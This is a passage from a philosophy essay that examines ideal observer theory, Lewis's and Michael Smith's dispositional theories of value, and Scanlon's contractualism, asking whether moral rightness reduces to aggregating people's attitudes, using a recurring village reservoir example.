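Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) probably gives the best-known modern version of this view. Firth proposed that to call an act wrong, or apply any other ethical term to it, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it "in such and such a way under such and such conditions." For wrongness, the reaction is roughly disapproval. The definition is absolutist, meaning that it contains no words like "I" or "my" whose meaning varies with the speaker (Campbell, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, 2018). It is also dispositional, meaning that it concerns how an ideal observer would react if there were one, just as salt is soluble even if it never touches water. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) credits this combination with explaining how people can really disagree about ethics. When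 one villager calls the flood right and another calls it wrong, they make incompatible claims about how any ideal observer would react, whereas two people who each report their own feelings do not contradict each other.

Harman discusses a technical problem with definitions of this form. A wrong act might have been right if impartial spectators had considered it, because it would then have served as a useful example. A possible solution is to have the spectators react to the act as it actually was, ignoring anything their own attention would add. Harman suspects that other versions of the problem would remain.

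Firth gives the observer six traits. Each of the first five removes something from ordinary preferences.

| Trait | What it means | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | She knows all the non-ethical facts | Wishes based on a mistake, such as wanting a reservoir that would leak |
| Omnipercipient | She imagines all these facts as vividly as if she were perceiving them | Indifference to losses that are easy to state and hard to picture |
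| Disinterested | She does not want anything because of which particular person it benefits | Each villager's wish for the option that is better for them |
| Dispassionate | She feels no emotions, such as jealousy or self-love, toward particular people as such | Loyalty to a friend or a grudge against the fifth villager |
| Consistent | She always reacts in the same way to the same act | Changes of mood |
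| Otherwise normal | In all other respects she is like an ordinary human being | Nothing |

The ideal observer is omniscient only about non-ethical facts, because the definition would be circular if she had to know what was right before she reacted. Even so, Firth thought that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God." He left love and compassion out of her traits. Campbell reports that Firth thought these may make someone a better person but make them a better moral judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them.

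We can give the traits one at a time to a villager who wants the reservoir. Once she is omniscient, she knows that the fifth person will end up at 4. Once she is omnipercipient, she cannot put his situation, or the gains of the other four, out of her mind. When she becomes disinterested, she stops caring that she is one of those who gain, and when she becomes dispassionate, she stops caring that the fifth person once insulted her. If she is also consistent, she will feel the same tomorrow. She now knows that four people would gain 2 each and one would lose 6, but none of these five traits determines how she reacts to that.

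The final trait has to settle it. Normal people tend to care about how many others benefit and to recoil from a large loss to one person. The number of people can therefore be one of the facts she reacts to, but it does not have to decide her reaction. The villagers' own moral judgments are evidence of how she would react, and better evidence than their preferences, since most of the objectors are judging against their own interests. But those judgments are not among the facts she reacts to, and like the guesses about the beans in the jar, they don't make the answer what it is.

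### Whether an observer without sympathy must add

Rawls's sympathetic spectator has to add up people's desires because he feels them all as if they were his own. Firth's definition does not mention sympathy, so this argument for aggregation does not apply to his observer. Rawls saw that a definition that assumes nothing about the spectator's psychology provides no principles to explain his approval. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not apply to Firth's observer as he defines her either. She only has to react the same way to the same act, a much weaker requirement than satisfying the axioms of expected utility. But something has to determine her reaction when people's interests conflict, and Firth's definition does not settle this because it leaves her psychology open.

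Campbell replaces Firth's observer with one who is properly informed, rational, benevolent and "otherwise minimal," meaning that her psychology is no more complex than those traits require. The result is a form of utilitarianism, and Campbell even accepts Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. He also observes that writers have often assumed a connection between ideal observers, benevolence and utilitarianism without arguing for it. The connection does need an argument, because a parent who loves five children equally may still refuse to ruin one child's prospects to improve the others' slightly. Caring about everyone's welfare does not by itself imply that four gains of 2 make up for a loss of 6. Campbell's requirement that the observer be minimal matters here, because an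 ordinary benevolent person may also have a sense of fairness that opposes choosing the larger total.

Firth relies on normal human psychology instead, which offers another way to argue for the reduction. If "normal" means typical, then the observer reacts to the valley as most people would if they were informed and disinterested, so a majority seems to settle the matter after all. But nobody could poll this majority, and most actual people might disagree with it. If "normal" does not mean typical, Firth's definition needs some other way to choose between a human psychology that accepts the flood and one that does not. Two observers might then meet the definition and react differently. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that Thomas Carson's version of the theory allows for such disagreement, while Charles Taliaferro sees no reason to expect it.

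A third possibility is to make the observer virtuous. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, considers a definition on which an act is right if and only if an unimpaired, omniscient and virtuous observer would judge it right. Virtues such as honesty and compassion might lead her to protect the fifth person without counting. Kawall acknowledges that this definition requires an independent account of the virtues. It would be circular if virtues were defined as the traits that lead people to act rightly.

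### Whether anyone could know the observer's reactions

Even if the observer has a definite reaction to every act, we may have no way to discover it. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in a discussion of Hume that Kawall quotes, objects that we "cannot begin to anticipate what her reactions might be." Acts and characters have subtle, long-term effects on many people, and an ideal observer would take account of all these effects, while we know very few of them. People who sincerely tried to work out her reactions would reach different answers, so she would not give them a common standard. Hume's general point of view is easier to use, because we need to consider only someone's usual effects on the people around them. Linda Zagzebski adds that anyone can be impartial by making an effort, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient, let alone how one would then feel.

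Kawall replies that we only need to predict the observer's reactions, not share her point of view. We can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. Firth was explaining what makes an act right, not telling people to imagine being omniscient whenever they make a decision. People can use whatever methods help them predict her reactions, such as talking to others who may notice biases they miss in themselves. Their predictions will sometimes be wrong, but few philosophers now think that knowledge requires certainty.

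Another objection is that an omniscient being might react to facts that would never occur to us. Her view of a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall sees no reason to take this seriously, and gives the example of Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. Day was well informed and virtuous, and there is no evidence that she considered things like the motion of comets when deciding whom to help. It would be strange if more knowledge or more virtue made such things relevant.

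This reply works well for cases like torture, where informed and decent people already agree. It is less helpful in the valley case. We can check our predictions about bats by watching them, but we have no ideal observer to watch. Kawall answers that people can know something without knowing that they know it. That may be true, but two villagers who disagree about the flood can both give this answer. Day's life is good evidence that suffering matters to a virtuous observer, but it is weaker evidence about whether such an observer would accept one person's large loss for the sake of four small gains.

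Kawall's methods also suggest that finding out what is right may involve something like aggregation, even if rightness does not consist in it. Villagers who discuss the reservoir, point out one another's biases and consult people they admire are pooling their moral attitudes, as people pool their guesses about the jar by averaging them. But the villagers have reason to give some attitudes more weight, since someone who has nothing to gain and has spent a day with the fifth person is a better guide to the observer's reaction than someone who has never spoken to him. And even if all five came to approve of the flood, they could all have misjudged how the observer would react.

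## The view that value is what we would desire to desire

The villagers cannot meet Firth's ideal observer, so they have to guess how she would react. A theory can replace her with a more familiar judge, ourselves under better conditions than usual. Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) is a symposium of three papers about theories of this kind, which explain value in terms of how people are disposed to respond to things. Lewis writes about value in general and Smith about rightness. Lewis and Smith both base their theories on desires, as Harsanyi does, but neither adds one person's desires to another's.

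Lewis (1999), in the reprint of *Dispositional theories of value*, holds that a thing of the right kind is a value just in case we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This raises five questions: what attitude valuing is, what kinds of thing people can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and how necessary the link is between values and our dispositions. Lewis calls his theory naturalistic because it reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, and subjective because it analyzes value in terms of our attitudes. People can still be wrong about value on this theory, since they can be wrong about how they would respond in ideal conditions.

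### Desiring to desire

Lewis's answer to the first question is that valuing something is desiring to desire it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he took this idea from Harry Frankfurt, whose *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict but does not care which desire moves him. Pomona College's notes on the paper quote a passage in which the unwilling addict can say that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own."

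Frankfurt's subject was free will. As an MIT OpenCourseWare handout explains, the unwilling addict acts on one of his desires whatever he does. So we cannot tell whether he had the will he wanted just by knowing that he did something he wanted to do.

Suppose we could measure an addict's desires, and his craving for a drug has a strength of 10 while his desire to leave it alone has a strength of 5. The sum of his first-order desires, those that are not about his other desires, favors the drug but leaves out his wish to be rid of the craving. If we included that wish with a strength of 3, the total would still favor the drug by 10 to 8. But this treats his second-order desire as one more desire competing with the craving, when it is a desire about whether the craving should have any influence. On Lewis's account, the addict does not value the drug, however strong his craving, because he does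 not desire to desire it.

A defender of Harsanyi's method could ask the addict to choose among whole outcomes: taking the drug, staying clean while craving it, and staying clean without the craving. He might rank the last far above the others, and a utility scale built from his choices would reflect his wish to be rid of the craving. But suppose there is no cure, and he would take the drug to avoid another night of craving. The scale then ranks taking the drug above staying clean with the craving, and his second-order desire makes no difference to that choice.

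There are other reasons to discount a craving. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from wanting it in a merely behavioral sense, which is being disposed to try to get it. An addict who reaches for the drug without enthusiasm wants it only in the behavioral sense, so this distinction could exclude his craving even if he had no second-order desires. The two tests give different results for an addict who finds the drug wonderful and hates that he does, since his attraction is genuine but he does not endorse it.

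Lewis's test also has to handle desires that a person wants only for some further purpose. An actor preparing to play an addict may want to crave a drug for a week, although he sees nothing valuable in it. A defender can probably deal with this by counting only the desires that a person wants to have for their own sake.

### What we can value, and who "we" are

If valuing a thing is desiring to desire it, people can value only what they can desire. Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis thought we can understand every desire as a desire about the person who has it. On this view, wanting to be courageous is wanting to have a certain property, and wanting there to be less pain is wanting to have the property of living in a world with less pain. Everyone in a world shares the second property, but one person can be courageous while her neighbor is not.

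Under Lewis's ideal conditions, a person has full imaginative acquaintance with a thing, meaning that she thoroughly imagines what it would be like for it to be real. Firth required similar vividness of his observer, but he also required disinterestedness, which Lewis does not. Different values may need different conditions. Someone may be able to fully imagine a solitary life of study, and also life in a large and noisy family, but not both at once. Each could then be a value even though no condition lets her fully appreciate both together. This fits Lewis's view that values are "diverse and incommensurable," but it is a difficulty for anyone who wants to put them all on one scale.

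Nolan explains that who counts as "we" in "what we would desire to desire" depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. If everyone who fully imagined kindness would desire to desire it, "we" can include everyone. If people's responses would differ, "we" covers a smaller group, and in the extreme case a person who calls something valuable speaks only for himself. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) discusses this failure to converge as a recurring problem for dispositional theories, and its title indicates that he favors a relativist answer.

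The fifth question is whether something could be a value even if we would not be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis thought not. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his argument that people ignore this possibility when they investigate values, which his theory explains by holding that "no such possibility exists." Before he would change his mind, he wanted a detailed story about some specific thing that is a value although we are not disposed to value it, or that is not a value although we are.

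Svavarsdóttir offers two challenges. The first is a person who cares a lot about keeping her surroundings clean and neat but doubts that this has great value. She recognizes that how much she cares about something may not match its value. Lewis might reply that she desires neatness without desiring to desire it, but she could be glad of her concern and still have the doubt. The second is that a god's will, rather than our dispositions, could presumably determine what is valuable, a possibility that religious traditions have described in detail. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, though one might still recommend it as a reform of that concept.

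It also seems that if values depend on our dispositions, cruelty would have been a value had we been disposed to desire to desire it. Lewis denies that his theory quite implies this, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort." One way to block the implication is to define "we" as people with the dispositions we actually have. We then judge the imagined cruel people by our own dispositions, and find nothing valuable in their cruelty. But they could judge us by their own dispositions in the same way.

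### Michael Smith's theory of rightness

Michael Smith finds such replies unsatisfying. Someone who cares about justice may dislike the version of himself in another possible world who cares only about himself. That other self would dislike him in return, and the two dislikes seem equally arbitrary.

Some attachments can be arbitrary without causing trouble. Michael Smith imagines asking the citizens of Leningrad why they fought for their city when the Germans besieged it in the Second World War. They would list the things they loved about it. If asked why they loved these things and not the attractions of Berlin, they could answer that they grew up in Leningrad. A person who fights for justice would not be content with that kind of answer, because she thinks justice deserves her devotion. Philippa Foot saw nothing wrong with regarding moral people as volunteers who simply love liberty and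 truth. Smith replies that such volunteers could dislike people who love other things but could not disapprove of them, because disapproval implies that the other person has made a mistake.

On Michael Smith's theory, an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with the principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. One candidate is a principle of limited altruism. If someone is in pain and you can relieve it by some act, that act is desirable, at least before other considerations are taken into account. A woman who believes that her neighbor is in pain and that she could help, but has no desire to, is therefore making a mistake in reasoning on this theory. Smith compares it to wanting an end without wanting the means to it.

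| | Lewis | Michael Smith |
|---|---|---|
| What the theory defines | Value | Right action |
| The attitude | Desiring to desire something | Desiring to do the act |
| The ideal conditions | Full imaginative acquaintance | Deliberation on valid principles of reason |
| Whose attitude | Ours, however many of us share it | The agent's, and that of any rational creature who reasons on the same principles |

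Michael Smith does not regard the theories as rivals. He writes in a note that a dispositional theory of rightness is "best thought of as derived from", among other things, a dispositional theory of value. He does not claim that it has to be, and he gives no further argument there. Still, his definition makes the order natural, because the principle of limited altruism specifies for an agent which acts are desirable, and explaining it requires some account of desirability. He is not sure that Lewis's account would serve, because he has reservations about how it connects value with motivation. A person can desire to desire something without yet desiring it, and Smith wants a rational person who judges an act right to have some desire to do it. Lewis thought that calling the disposition to value genuine values a part of "rationality" was only juggling terms.

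If Michael Smith is correct, nobody needs to aggregate attitudes. Every rational creature who reasoned well from the same principles would reach the same desire, so one careful person's answer would be as good as a million people's. Similarly, the number of students who correctly add 7 and 5 does not explain why the answer is 12.

On this view, it is less clear that rightness depends on attitudes. The theory defines rightness by what an agent would desire, but the principles determine what she would desire, and they may be valid whatever anybody wants. If so, her desires match what is right without making it right, like accurate guesses about the number of beans in the jar. Michael Smith also allows that no such principles may exist. Every judgment that an act is right would then be false, unless we revised our idea of rightness, for example by adopting a relativistic theory of it. His case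 against aggregating attitudes is convincing, but it rests on his view of reason and not on the role he gives to desire.

### Counting second-order desires

Lewis does not rely on principles of reason in this way, so the reduction claim threatens his theory more. Second-order desires are still desires, and they can be selfish. Suppose one of the four villagers who would gain from the reservoir keeps thinking about the fifth person's loss. He finds this sympathy inconvenient, so he desires to desire the reservoir wholeheartedly, but only for his own comfort. If he fully imagined the fifth person's life, he might become more sympathetic and give up this second-order desire, but he might not, and Lewis does not require him to be impartial.

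It is also unclear why second-order desires should have more authority than others. If an addict's craving does not deserve weight merely because he has it, the same may be true of his desire to be rid of it. A gentle boy in a violent family may be ashamed of his gentleness and want to want to fight. Here his first-order desires seem the better guide. Lewis can reply that the boy might lose this second-order desire if he fully imagined what fighting is like. This is a good reply, but it relies on the conditions in which the boy forms the desire, not on the fact that the desire is about another desire.

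We can also count second-order desires across people. Suppose all five villagers fully imagine both futures, and four of them then desire to desire that the valley stay dry. Their preferences favored flooding 4 to 1, but their second-order desires oppose it 4 to 1. Both results come from counting attitudes, though the attitudes counted are different. We could instead add up the strengths of the second-order desires. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not limit what people's preferences are about, so it would also apply to their idealized preferences if these satisfied his axioms. Lewis might deny that they would, because people with incommensurable values may be unable to compare every pair of gambles.

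Extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 and Bostrom later discussed, combines people's desires about their own desires with a measure of how much people agree. The designers still have to choose how much agreement an AI needs before it acts.

Lewis's theory does not include a count, however. The result of a vote applies even to a villager who loses it, but Lewis's "we" excludes a villager who would not respond as the others do under his ideal conditions, so when the others call something valuable, they are not making a claim about her. Defenders of the reduction claim would have to add a rule for overruling her. Their reason for adding one would come from the villagers' need to decide together what to do with the valley, not from Lewis's account of value.

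Counting also differs from the way people usually find out what they value. Svavarsdóttir describes the standard method as getting clear about what a thing is like and seeing whether one responds to it. She suggests that people who hold a dispositional theory should treat this exercise as the point of asking what is valuable. An oracle who announced the answer would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the killer when we have just started a thriller. If she is right, a machine that perfectly predicted everyone's idealized desires and reported the total would still leave out part of what the villagers wanted from asking the question.

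### Nolan on Lewis and maximizing

Lewis's theory may also lead to a kind of aggregation within one person. Nolan argues that Lewis's account of value pushes him toward consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends ultimately on how much value it produces. Lewis himself called consequentialism "all wrong as everyday ethics" and gave great importance to loyalty, honor and friendship.

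If what is valuable is what we would desire to desire, value motivates people because a coherent person's desires match the desires she wants to have. The difficulty is explaining why duty would motivate her when it conflicts with value. Suppose morality forbids her to steal from a friend, even though she could do more good for strangers with the money. If value consists only in the good that people receive, stealing produces more of it, so her desire for value gives her no reason to obey. Lewis thought that all motivation depends on desire, so he could not say that recognizing a duty motivates her by itself. Nolan asks why she would not ignore the prohibition, since she wants to want to pursue value.

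One possible answer is that duties can produce desires. In Nolan's example, a captain orders a soldier to plant a flag on a hill, and the soldier does it because he wants to follow orders. He acts to satisfy his desires, but the order explains the desire and not the reverse. Lewis thought rational people maximize expected value. Nolan uses the example to show that someone who does this need not be a consequentialist, even though we can represent almost any pattern of duties as maximizing something. The example does not solve the problem about motivation, because Lewis wanted to explain morality in terms of psychology and would still have to say where the duties come from.

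Nolan's solution is to let values be relative to the agent. An agent-neutral value gives everybody the same goal, such as reducing the amount of pain in the world. An agent-relative value gives each person her own goal, such as being loyal to her own friends. A woman with this value can refuse to steal from her friend and still maximize what she values, because her own loyalty matters more to her, in this case, than the additional good she could do for strangers.

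Nolan finds support for this reading in two letters that Lewis wrote to the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1991. Lewis distinguished pursuing a value, which means trying to have it oneself, from promoting it, which means trying to make it more common or to make the world as a whole have it. He treated the wish to keep one's hands clean as a further value that people can pursue or promote. Suppose flooding this valley would prevent similar floods in two others. Someone who promotes the value of not ruining one's neighbors would flood it, while someone who pursues that value would refuse to ruin her own neighbor.

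Nolan concludes that Lewis was more or less an agent-relative consequentialist, but he is cautious. In the letters, Lewis was contrasting consequentialists with people who believe in duties, while elsewhere he seems to prefer an ethics of virtue to either. Nolan also suggests that Lewis may not have held a constant view.

Even if this reading is correct, maximizing one's own values is different from adding up other people's. The woman who refuses to ruin her neighbor might give no weight to what the other villagers want. Agent-relative values also make a common total harder to find, because two people who both value loyalty to their friends can want incompatible things when those friends quarrel. Gibbard would reply that such people, like the two fathers at the river, could do better by their own standards if they agreed on a common scale. Someone who accepts Lewis's theory of value could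 accept that argument, but it depends on what people have reason to agree to, which Lewis's theory does not cover.

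## The view that rightness comes from principles no one could reasonably reject

Gibbard looked for terms of living together that nobody could reasonably reject, and he expected those terms to add up what people have at stake. T. M. Scanlon, who gave this condition its best-known form, long argued that it rules out such adding. He introduced his theory, contractualism, in a 1982 essay and developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, on this view, all wrong acts are ones we cannot justify to other people.

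### Comparing objections one at a time

In its 1998 form, Scanlon's test has four steps.

1. List the principles that might govern the case. In the valley, one principle permits people to flood land when this brings several neighbors a small gain and one neighbor a large loss. The other forbids it.
2. Work out how each person would fare if people generally followed each principle. A person's objection to a principle is stronger the more she would lose under it compared with the alternatives.
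3. Compare the objections one at a time. A reasonable person withdraws her objection if every alternative would burden somebody else more.
4. Discard each principle that still faces an objection. If no principle that permits the act is left, the act is wrong.

A person can object to a principle only on her own behalf, not on behalf of a group or because the principle makes the world worse overall. But her objection need not concern her welfare. She can object to a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if a lottery would have given her the same burden, because it treats her race as a reason to burden her. She also knows who she is, unlike the people in Rawls's theory, who choose principles without knowing their own place in society.

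In the valley, the fifth person loses 6 under a principle that permits flooding. Each of the other four misses a gain of 2 under a principle that forbids it. The strongest objection to permitting the flood is therefore three times as strong as any objection to forbidding it, so flooding is wrong. Now suppose the reservoir would benefit 100 people instead of four.

| | Objections to permitting the flood | Objections to forbidding the flood |
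|---|---|---|
| Strongest single objection | 6 | 2 |
| Sum with 4 gainers | 6 | 8 |
| Sum with 100 gainers | 6 | 200 |

Harsanyi's observer already favored flooding, and with 100 gainers he has hardly any doubt, but Scanlon's comparison is still 6 against 2.

Some losses are still permissible on this view. If the reservoir made the fifth person worse off by 1 and one neighbor better off by 5, the neighbor would have the stronger objection, so the fifth person could not reasonably reject the principle that permits it.

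The figures also simplify the test, which compares principles rather than single acts. Suppose villagers build five reservoirs over the years and a different person loses each time. Everyone then gains 2 four times and loses 6 once, for a net gain of 2, so nobody can object that the permissive principle makes his life go worse overall. Scanlon accepts this kind of adding because the gains and losses fall within one life. But he also counts the value of security, so a farmer who cannot rely on keeping his fields has a reason to object before anyone floods them.

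Scanlon also appeals to security to answer a case from Derek Parfit. Grey could give an organ to White, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If we compared only these two losses, Grey would have to give up the organ, but most people think he need not. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, replies that under a general requirement to hand over organs, White could keep this one only until someone else needed it more. That weakens the reason to want the requirement, and everyone has a reason to want secure possession of their own organs.

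### Why persons are separate

The argument against adding objections goes back to Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. The woman who goes to the dentist gets the benefit herself, but the fifth villager does not receive his neighbors' gains. If 100 people stand to gain 200 units of welfare between them, none of them would receive all 200, so nobody can object to missing that total. Scanlon similarly doubts John Stuart Mill's claim that the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons," because it is not clear to him that such an aggregate has a good.

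Contractualists can do without adding because they compare reasons instead of pains. I can withdraw my objection if I learn that your reason is stronger than mine, but my pain doesn't go away because yours is worse. A utilitarian who works only with pleasures and pains needs some way to total them when people's interests conflict.

Scanlon's best-known illustration is the transmitter room case. A technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and the company can stop them only by interrupting a match that millions of people are watching. If small pleasures add up without limit, enough viewers would justify leaving him there. On Scanlon's test, the number of viewers makes no difference, because each would miss part of a match, and none can reasonably insist on watching it when that means leaving the technician in pain.

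The separateness of persons explains why the viewers' enjoyment does not compensate the technician. It less clearly explains why the number of people affected should never matter, since five deaths are also separate losses to five people.

### Saving five or saving one

The encyclopedia entry illustrates this difficulty with a case from an article by John Taurek. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one swimmer on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock, and anyone he does not rescue will drown. Each swimmer has the same objection to a principle that leaves him to die. None of the five can object to the deaths of the other four, because those deaths do not happen to him. The strongest objections on each side are therefore equal, so perhaps the lifeguard should toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. But most people think he should save the five.

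In 1998 Scanlon replied with a tie-breaking argument. If there were one swimmer on each rock, their claims would balance. If a second swimmer is on the first rock and the lifeguard still tosses a coin, he is acting as if she were not there. She can complain that her life ought to make some difference, and her claim breaks the tie.

Michael Otsuka objected that this argument does not identify any single person with a strong enough reason. Each of the two swimmers on the first rock has a reason to want rescue, but each one's reason is only as strong as that of the swimmer on the other rock. Scanlon now agrees, and calls his earlier ban on adding people's reasons together a mistake. He says the second swimmer's complaint that she makes no difference is a criticism of the test rather than another personal reason, because comparing only the strongest reason on each side ignores everyone else's.

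His new argument still allows only individuals to object, but it changes what an objector has to consider. The single swimmer has a reason to reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the five, because his life is at stake. But he must weigh that reason against the reasons of all five, and the reasons one person weighs ordinarily add up. A father may have enough reason to leave work early because his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her practice, even if neither reason would be enough alone. One of the five claims counterbalances the single swimmer's, and the other four make it unreasonable for him to reject the principle.

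This shows that the lifeguard may save the five, but not yet that he must. Suppose four swimmers, whom Scanlon calls W, X, Y and Z, are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other. W objects to a principle that lets the lifeguard save the smaller group. She cannot add the lives of X, Y and Z to her objection, since they are not her reasons. But if she rejects the principle, A, B and C will die and X, Y and Z will live. The three lives saved balance the three lost, so the deaths of A, B and C no longer prevent her from rejecting the principle, and her own life is sufficient reason to do so. X, Y and Z can each argue in the same way. So if the lifeguard saves the smaller group, he wrongs each of the four.

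When the claims are equal, this argument leads to the same verdict as counting the people on each side. Scanlon says the explanation is different because each objection still belongs to one person. That is true, but the lives of X, Y and Z now have to count for something in the reasoning, and in 1998 they did not.

### Adding only comparable claims

Unequal claims are harder. The encyclopedia entry gives an example suggested by Parfit, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. If we compare objections one at a time, we should spare the one person, which few people would accept. But if we add up every claim, however small, the viewers' claims can together outweigh the technician's again.

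Limited aggregation is the view that we may add claims only if they are comparable in size to the strongest claim on the other side. A million people facing almost a century of agony have claims comparable to the one person's, so we add them and spare the million. A viewer's claim to see the match is trivial compared with the technician's, so we ignore it however many viewers there are. Scanlon credits Frances Kamm with drawing his attention to this idea of relevance, and now thinks he should have used it to handle the transmitter room case instead of banning addition altogether.

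The revision leaves the fifth villager less secure. If three gains of 2 counterbalance one loss of 6, the fourth gain makes his objection unreasonable, and his neighbors may flood the valley. Scanlon could avoid this by holding that it takes more than three or four such gains to counterbalance the loss, but 100 might still be enough. To protect the fifth villager against any number of neighbors, Scanlon would have to say that gains of 2 are not relevant to a loss of 6. He admits that he has no general account of relevance or of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

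He does say that relevance depends on more than size. In the transmitter room, the company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken money for it. The technician's pain cancels any obligation this creates, so no viewers' claims remain to be added up. When the company schedules routine maintenance, however, both the viewers' reasons and the number of viewers count.

Limited aggregation can also produce a cycle. Suppose we should prevent enough cases of paralysis rather than one death, and enough broken fingers rather than those cases of paralysis, but one death rather than any number of broken fingers. Such a cycle violates transitivity, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorems. Scanlon is willing to say that what a reason contributes depends on the other reasons present, so he can deny that there is a single ranking of the three. But that doesn't settle what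 someone should do when choosing among all three at once.

### Parfit's convergence argument

Parfit thought that contractualists should drop the restriction to single persons. In one of his cases, Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless we help. We can either help Blue live to 70 and do nothing for the others, or help everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second plan, and each of the others would lose 5 under the first. If we compare single losses, we should help only Blue, a conclusion Parfit considered clearly false.

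Parfit also argued that the restriction sometimes gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. If Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each, most of us would relieve Blue. Parfit thought this is because Blue would otherwise be so much worse off than the others, not because the others may not pool their complaints. The original valley case fits both explanations, because the fifth villager loses the most and also ends up worst off. If he instead fell from 20 to 14 while his neighbors rose from 10 to 12, he would still lose the most, but he would remain the best off, and his objection seems weaker. Scanlon is inclined to agree that the strength of a reason can depend on how badly off someone would otherwise be.

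In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit starts from Kant and argues that the best version of contractualism agrees with rule consequentialism, which holds that acts are wrong if they break the principles that would make things go best.

1. We ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose as universal laws.
2. The only principles that everyone could rationally choose are those that would make things go best.
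3. If there is only one relevant principle that everyone could rationally choose, nobody's objection to it can be as strong as the strongest objection to every alternative.
4. Nobody could therefore reasonably reject the principles that would make things go best.

If this is right, the three theories condemn the same acts. The third step seems open to counterexamples. Suppose a principle permitting floods like ours would make things go best. The fifth villager loses 6 under it, and nobody loses more than 2 under the alternative, so his objection appears the strongest. Parfit's reply depends on removing two of Scanlon's restrictions, so that people may pool their complaints and may also object that a principle makes things go worse impersonally. The other villagers can then reject the fifth villager's favored principle on those grounds. His complaint is as strong as before, but he can no longer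 reasonably insist on it.

A contractualist can answer that this argument shows only that some version of contractualism agrees with rule consequentialism. The restrictions made Scanlon's theory an alternative to utilitarianism, and someone who accepts it because it protects the fifth villager has little reason to drop them. Parfit relied on intuitions about cases to argue that the restrictions are mistaken, and defenders of the restrictions may suspect that some of these intuitions are those of a consequentialist. Even if the two theories agreed on every verdict, they would explain the verdicts differently. For a rule consequentialist, flooding is right because the principle that permits it makes things go best. Scanlon thinks that such facts matter only through the reasons of particular people.

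His own revision weakens the defense a little, since he no longer holds the strictest form of the first restriction. On his current view, many small claims can defeat one person's large objection, but they still cannot combine into an objection held by the group.

### Whether reasons or attitudes decide

None of this establishes that contractualism is a theory of mind-dependent rightness. That depends on what makes it reasonable to reject a principle.

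Scanlon admits only personal reasons for rejecting a principle, which concern how it would affect someone's life. This rules out rejecting a principle because it permits wrong acts. If that reason were allowed, we would need to know which acts are wrong before we could apply the test, and the test would be useless. On his account, calling a rejection reasonable means that the person has sufficient reason for it, given other people's reasons of the same kind. He compares this with calling a belief reasonable in light of the evidence, which is not a moral judgment. But he grants that deciding which claims are relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question," so the test may not explain all of morality in nonmoral terms.

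According to Scanlon, normative facts about people's reasons determine what is reasonable. He somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. Rightness depends on what people could reasonably reject, not on what they do reject, so the fifth villager's reason to object counts even if he is too deferential to complain. An AI that followed this theory would not have to poll anyone, but it would have to learn a good deal about people's lives.

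If these facts hold whatever anybody's attitudes are, then attitudes do not make acts right. People's desires can still affect what they have reason to object to. For example, a man who loves the sound of a river has more reason to object to a dam. But this does not make rightness mind-dependent in the relevant sense, since a utilitarian realist also lets people's pleasures and pains affect what is right. On this reading, contractualism is not a counterexample to the reduction claim, which is only about mind-dependent rightness.

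The alternative is to let each person's attitudes determine her reasons. Gerald Gaus, as Scanlon describes him, comes close to this. For Gaus, a principle is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no principle on the matter. A citizen's reasons follow from her own standards, whatever these are, provided that others can understand them. Attitudes play a much larger role in this theory, but it gives everyone a veto. Scanlon objects that a single person who thinks that the needy do not deserve help could block any duty to help them. Likewise, a villager who wants the reservoir and cares nothing for the man who loses by it may prefer no principle to one that forbids the flood, and nobody could then justify the prohibition to him.

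A philosopher who finds this unacceptable could keep attitudes and drop the veto. For example, the strength of a person's objection might be how much she would want to avoid the burden if she fully understood it, and we could compare these objections one at a time. Rightness would then depend on attitudes without adding them, but the method would still turn several people's attitudes into one verdict, as any aggregation rule does. It would also need a reason to compare objections one at a time, or to add only those of similar size, instead of adding them all. If that reason must also come from attitudes, and the villagers disagree about it, they need another rule to combine their opinions about rules. Scanlon can appeal to facts about reasons here, though he describes them as "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)" and allows that some moral questions may have no definite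 answer.

### Contractualism for AI

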